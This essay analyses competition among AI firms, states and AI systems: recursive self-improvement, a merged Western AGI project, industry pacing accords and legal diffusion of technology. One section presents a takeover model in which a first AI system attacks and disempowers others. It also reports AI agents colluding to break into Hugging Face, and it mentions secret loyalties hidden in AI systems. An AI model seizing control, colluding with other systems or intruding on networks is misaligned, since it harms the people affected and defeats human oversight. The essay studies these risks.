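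OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said its contract also excluded domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, though critics doubted the wording was as strict. Anthropic sued the government, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against the company.

The government's need for Anthropic's AI gave the company some leverage, but competition reduced it because the government could get something similar from other suppliers. The court, as an independent branch of government, protected the company more effectively, at least for a while.

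Ordinary workers had a smaller part in the dispute. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's restrictions, but it did not stop OpenAI from signing an agreement with the Pentagon. If enough of them had threatened to leave, their employers might have been less willing to offer the Pentagon looser terms.

The dispute also shows a drawback of buying AI from several suppliers. Using several suppliers makes a secret loyalty in one company's systems less dangerous, because the government does not rely on that company for everything, but it also makes it easier for the government to replace a company that refuses an order. Preventing this would require the companies to keep to the same limits, or a legislature to impose limits on the government.

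## What automation does to rivalry among firms, states and AI systems

The Pentagon found another supplier within hours of its break with Anthropic because several companies made AI of similar quality. But for rivalry to last, the companies also have to stay similarly strong, notice early when one pulls ahead, and keep wanting different outcomes. AI could weaken all of these conditions, mainly because it can speed up its own development.

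### A lead that keeps changing hands

OpenAI was clearly ahead of other companies in 2023, having released its model GPT-4 that March. In November, Vipra and Korinek (2023) predicted in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several. Training a model costs a great deal, but answering one more question costs little. If training costs $1 billion, a firm with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a firm with 10 million has to recover $100.

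So far no single firm has kept the lead. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. GPT-4 led it for roughly a year, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

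Some of those changes only replaced one model with a newer one from the same company. Turnover between companies has still been high, with 12 changes since GPT-4 according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data.

Developers outside the leading group are not far behind either. Some release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag higher for some tasks, at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the newest open models could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

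In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue against the prediction that AI will become a monopoly. One argument for that prediction is that a company with more users collects more data, which improves its model and attracts more users. They answer that developers now compete mainly to build virtual environments in which models learn by doing, so having a lot of user data matters less than it did. They add that some market power may help customers, because a company that expects high profits has more reason to invest in something new.

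This answer is reasonable for prices and quality but less reassuring about political power. A market with three firms can be highly innovative and still have too few firms to resist one that tries to take control, or to make collusion difficult.

### Chips, money and customers

Companies with competing AI models often depend on the same suppliers. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes parts of the AI supply chain as monopolies or oligopolies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, took in $89 billion from data centres in the three months to late July 2026, according to Fortune. The LPE Project, a network of scholars who study law and political economy, warns that a company that rents out computers and also makes its own AI could favour its own products over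 those of competitors that rent from it.

Few firms can afford to compete on this scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of them also own parts of their competitors. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, in which Google and Amazon had already invested.

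Sales to businesses are concentrated too, though the leading companies' positions are not secure. Menlo Ventures, itself an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what businesses spent on access to language models. OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%.

Because of this concentration, similar test scores can hide large differences in power. Two companies might have equally good models, but one might have enough chips to run a million copies and the other only 10,000. If both use their models to look for flaws in a bank's software, and the work divides easily, the first would finish in a day what would take the second more than three months. People who download an open-weight model are also limited by the number of chips they can use.

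The scores may also make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, so the index overrates some models. On private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, the gap between open models and the leaders seems to be wider, perhaps almost twice as wide. The index also ranks only models that outsiders can test, and a company may keep a stronger one for its own use.

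### When AI improves AI

A lead of a few months matters little while progress is slow. Suppose the leader is always four months ahead on a simple measure of capability, such as how much research an AI system can do in a day.

| Time for capability to double | How far ahead the leader is |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| Half a month | 256 times |

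The follower always reaches each level four months after the leader, but as progress speeds up, the same four-month lag means a much larger difference in power. This gap grows faster than one caused by the economies of scale that worry Buterin, which might take generations to separate two firms.

AI could cause such an acceleration by doing AI research. Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that because each generation of AI can help design the next, the leader may pull further ahead until others struggle to catch up. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If it is happening at every leading company, it may not favour any one of them, but the table shows why even a shared acceleration could be dangerous.

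Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether the feedback can sustain itself yet. By this they mean that progress would keep accelerating even if companies hired no more researchers and bought no more chips. Their condition is

*r* × *x* × 6.5 > 1.

Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. The number 6.5 converts gains in algorithmic efficiency into points on Epoch's index, where a 1% gain adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. *x* is the proportion by which each extra point raises research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 1, so the feedback sustains itself if *x* is more than about 15%.

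Cunningham and colleagues had very little evidence about *x*. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining at present, though it seems to be getting stronger.

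Feedback of this strength would still magnify a lead. If a company raised its research effort by 10%, its algorithms would eventually improve by 10%. The better AI would then add almost 6% to its research, the next round would add about 3.5%, and the total gain would level off at around 24%. If each point were worth 20% instead of 9%, every round would be about 1.3 times as large as the one before, so the total would never level off.

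The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. Putting that number into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. On the other hand, they think the engineers very probably overstated their gains. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, each unit of effort achieves less than they assume, which raises the threshold.

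The calculation also leaves out money. A better model earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which help train a better model. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through research. But it could widen the gap between a company with many customers and one with few, even if the feedback through algorithms never became self-sustaining.

Physical limits, however, restrict how far a leader can pull ahead. If training a new model takes four months, a leader with a four-month lead can finish only one new generation before a follower reaches the leader's starting point. Chips and power stations take even longer to build. Opposition from local residents also slows companies down, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Residents can resist projects even if companies don't need them as workers, as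 long as they keep a say over what companies build near them.

The acceleration might also be confined to work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. AI would then improve much more slowly at tasks like managing a factory or winning an election, which would limit what a leader could do with its advantage. But a computer can also check fairly easily whether an AI has found a flaw in a rival's software, so a narrow acceleration might still give the leader the skill it needed to disable its rivals.

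On current evidence, no company has a runaway lead, and the frequent changes in which company is ahead also suggest this. But nearly all of those changes happened while AI contributed little to AI research. Like the rivals in Hirshleifer's model, the companies may have coexisted only because a small advantage did not yet make much difference to the outcome.

### One Western project?

Governments could end competition among the leading AI companies by combining them into a single project. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

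A single project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to skip safety tests. It would also have more chips than any company has now, which could extend the American lead over China. If the lead grew from six months to a year, the project could stop for six months to test a dangerous system and still be ahead.

China could respond by combining its own companies, in which case the lead might not grow. It could also blockade Taiwan or try harder to steal the model. A large government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and leaders who had justified it as a way of beating China would find it awkward to pause. Competition between companies can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and want to appear responsible to customers.

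The effect on security is just as uncertain. Thieves would have fewer targets, and the government could protect the project better than most companies protect themselves. But a more valuable target would attract more determined thieves, and a project with enough buildings and staff might have as many weak points as several companies combined.

Forethought is more confident about the effect on power. Today an engineer at one company can recognise another company's false claims. If there were only one project, few outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had built a secret loyalty into its systems. Companies also have to sell their best models to keep up with competitors, which gives the rest of the world access. A project without competitors could keep its best systems to itself and break any promise of access or oversight without losing customers to a rival.

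The merger would also weaken the separation between companies and the state. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and then go to court, because it was a private company with other customers. The managers of a national project would probably answer to the president, who would have much less need to bargain with them.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, though it stresses that nobody should be confident either way. The case is mostly qualitative. Someone who thinks rushed development is likely to cause a catastrophe could accept the whole argument about power and still prefer one project. But Forethought does identify a real difference between the dangers of rushed development and concentrated power. Regulation could slow several competing companies, whereas it is hard to see what would restrain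 a single project that had become more powerful than its regulators.

### Agreements among competitors

Rivals can also stop restraining one another without merging. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit noted that it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

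None of these terms combines the companies or requires them to move at the same speed. If the auditors published what they found, the accord could help rivalry by making it harder for one company to pull ahead in secret. The risk lies more in the relationship the accord creates, because six companies that meet the president together may come to settle matters with him that they used to contest.

Amodei had already asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. It called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Staff at AI developers had made a similar appeal in their July letter. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's view. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying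 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

The safety argument for coordination is strong. Suppose two companies would each gain 50 if both developed AI slowly, but only 30 if both rushed, because of the greater risk of an accident. A company that rushes alone gains 70 and leaves the other with 10. Each does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with 30. Neither can fix this by being careful alone, but an agreement could give both of them 50 if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

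Companies that can check one another's work and punish cheating have what they need to run a cartel. They could use the same meetings to divide up customers, hold down engineers' pay, or agree that no government would get better terms from any of them. This is why competition law normally treats agreements to restrict output with suspicion. A legislature could permit agreements on safety alone, require a public record of what the companies decided, and set a date for the permission to end.

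A slowdown also affects which developers can compete. If only the leading companies paused for four months, the developers of open-weight models could make up their average lag in that time, which would strengthen rivalry. The leaders would therefore have a reason to insist that everyone join. If everyone did, the followers would not catch up, and the rules for training a model might become too expensive for newcomers to meet. But a general slowdown would also delay any runaway lead, perhaps long enough for courts and legislatures to prepare.

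Governments can still restrain companies that cooperate with each other. On 30 September, the day after the accord, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Signing the accord had therefore not ended federal scrutiny. Axios reported that the investigation concerned safety and had been going on for weeks, so it is not evidence that officials suspected the companies of colluding. The independence of that scrutiny is doubtful, since Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025.

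### One AI system or many

If AI systems come to act for themselves, rivalry between their owners may matter less than rivalry between the systems. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem* whether the first powerful system to seek control would defeat all the others. In their model, an attack permanently disempowers any system that has not prepared a defence. The first system prevails if

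attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how long after the first system the second one appears. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10, the second system is ready on day 25 and survives. Now let better AI halve the time needed for both attack and defence. The attack comes on day 15, and the defence is not ready until day 20. Faster AI has helped the attacker although it sped up both sides equally, because it did nothing to shorten the lag.

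A shorter lag therefore makes it more likely that several systems survive. The median AI model has recently led Epoch's index for seven weeks. If the lag between the first two such systems were the same, and a defence took three weeks, the first system would have to prepare its attack in under ten weeks. Nobody knows whether that is realistic. The theoretical model also assumes that one successful attack is final and that the first system wants to attack as soon as it can. A system that doubted its chances, or that gained more by trading, might wait.

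How long attack and defence take depends partly on how much effort each side makes. Suppose the defender's software has ten flaws and each side has time to find one. The defender has only a one in ten chance of having repaired the flaw the attacker found. If both have time to find all ten, the defender can repair them all. So attackers may have the advantage in a hurried contest but lose it when defenders can search thoroughly.

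Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably be safer with many systems than with one. Even if each system had only a 10% chance of sharing human values, about a tenth of a large population would be on people's side, and people might hold the balance of power among some of the others. People could also learn from their mistakes, because a badly designed first system would matter less if it could not stop anyone from building a better second one.

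The paper acknowledges that wars between such systems could kill people whom no system meant to harm. Competition might also favour systems that neglect human welfare. A system that devoted a tenth of its resources to human welfare would grow more slowly than one that devoted everything to growth, and the faster-growing system could eventually dominate even if most systems had started out caring about people.

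All of this assumes that the systems oppose one another. The testing organisation METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents OpenAI was testing had worked together that July to break into the AI company Hugging Face. Cooperation among copies of one model is good evidence that running many copies does not provide independent checks. It is much weaker evidence about models from competing developers, which have different training and may have different goals. Copies can also diverge, because they receive different instructions and remember different things.

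*How to Count AIs* proposes making the boundaries between AI systems clearer by creating a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI systems. Each company would hold its own money and computing power, and only systems with its digital certificate could act for it. The systems running a company would have a reason to keep out any system with different goals, which might waste or steal the resources they needed. Over time, companies that let in the wrong systems would go bankrupt, and those that survived would each pursue a consistent set of goals.

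If AI systems ran separate companies for human owners, they might become real competitors, much as differences in property divide people into Madison's factions. But copies with the same goals could run a hundred of these companies and cooperate through all of them, so companies registered as independent would really be one power. The human owners could restrain them somewhat, but only while they understood what their companies were doing.

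### Spreading the technology by law

Buterin proposes that governments make technology spread where it no longer does so by itself. His examples include the European Union's requirement that electronic devices use a common charging socket, bans on non-compete agreements, and software licences that require people who build on shared code to share their own changes. He also suggests taxing products according to how much of their technology the maker keeps secret.

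Applied to AI, this approach would aim to shorten the lag. Some diffusion already happens without any law, partly because Chinese companies such as Z.ai release strong open-weight models. In this case, rivalry between states helps people in many countries, but the releases could stop if those companies took the lead and decided to charge for their models. A legal duty would be more dependable, but the companies with the most to lose would lobby against it, and the state would have to be strong enough to overrule them.

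A more serious objection is that spreading a dangerous technology increases the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. If each user has a 0.1% chance of causing one in a given year, the total risk that year is about 0.5% with five users and about 63% with a thousand. On these figures, people who fear engineered diseases or attacks on power grids have a strong reason to prefer that only a few well-guarded companies have the technology, even if that somewhat weakens the balance of power.

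Buterin replies that the world should invest heavily in defensive technology, such as secure software and early warning of epidemics, and share it openly. If better defences stopped 99 out of every 100 attempts, the risk from a thousand users would fall from 63% to about 1%. People would then have less reason to accept concentrated power for the sake of safety. His proposal works only where defence can keep up with attacks, which may be easier for software than for diseases.

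Recent experience with software supports both sides. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws by itself. Defenders had the technology first, and Anthropic's partners were already using it to find and repair flaws. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. But in October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

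One compromise would be to give defenders new capabilities before everyone else. If open models are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, defenders have roughly that long to prepare. However, somebody would have to choose which organisations counted as defenders, and the chosen organisations would have an advantage over everyone else during those months. A government that used the time to secure its surveillance systems would be harder for criminals to attack, but its citizens would also find it harder to resist.
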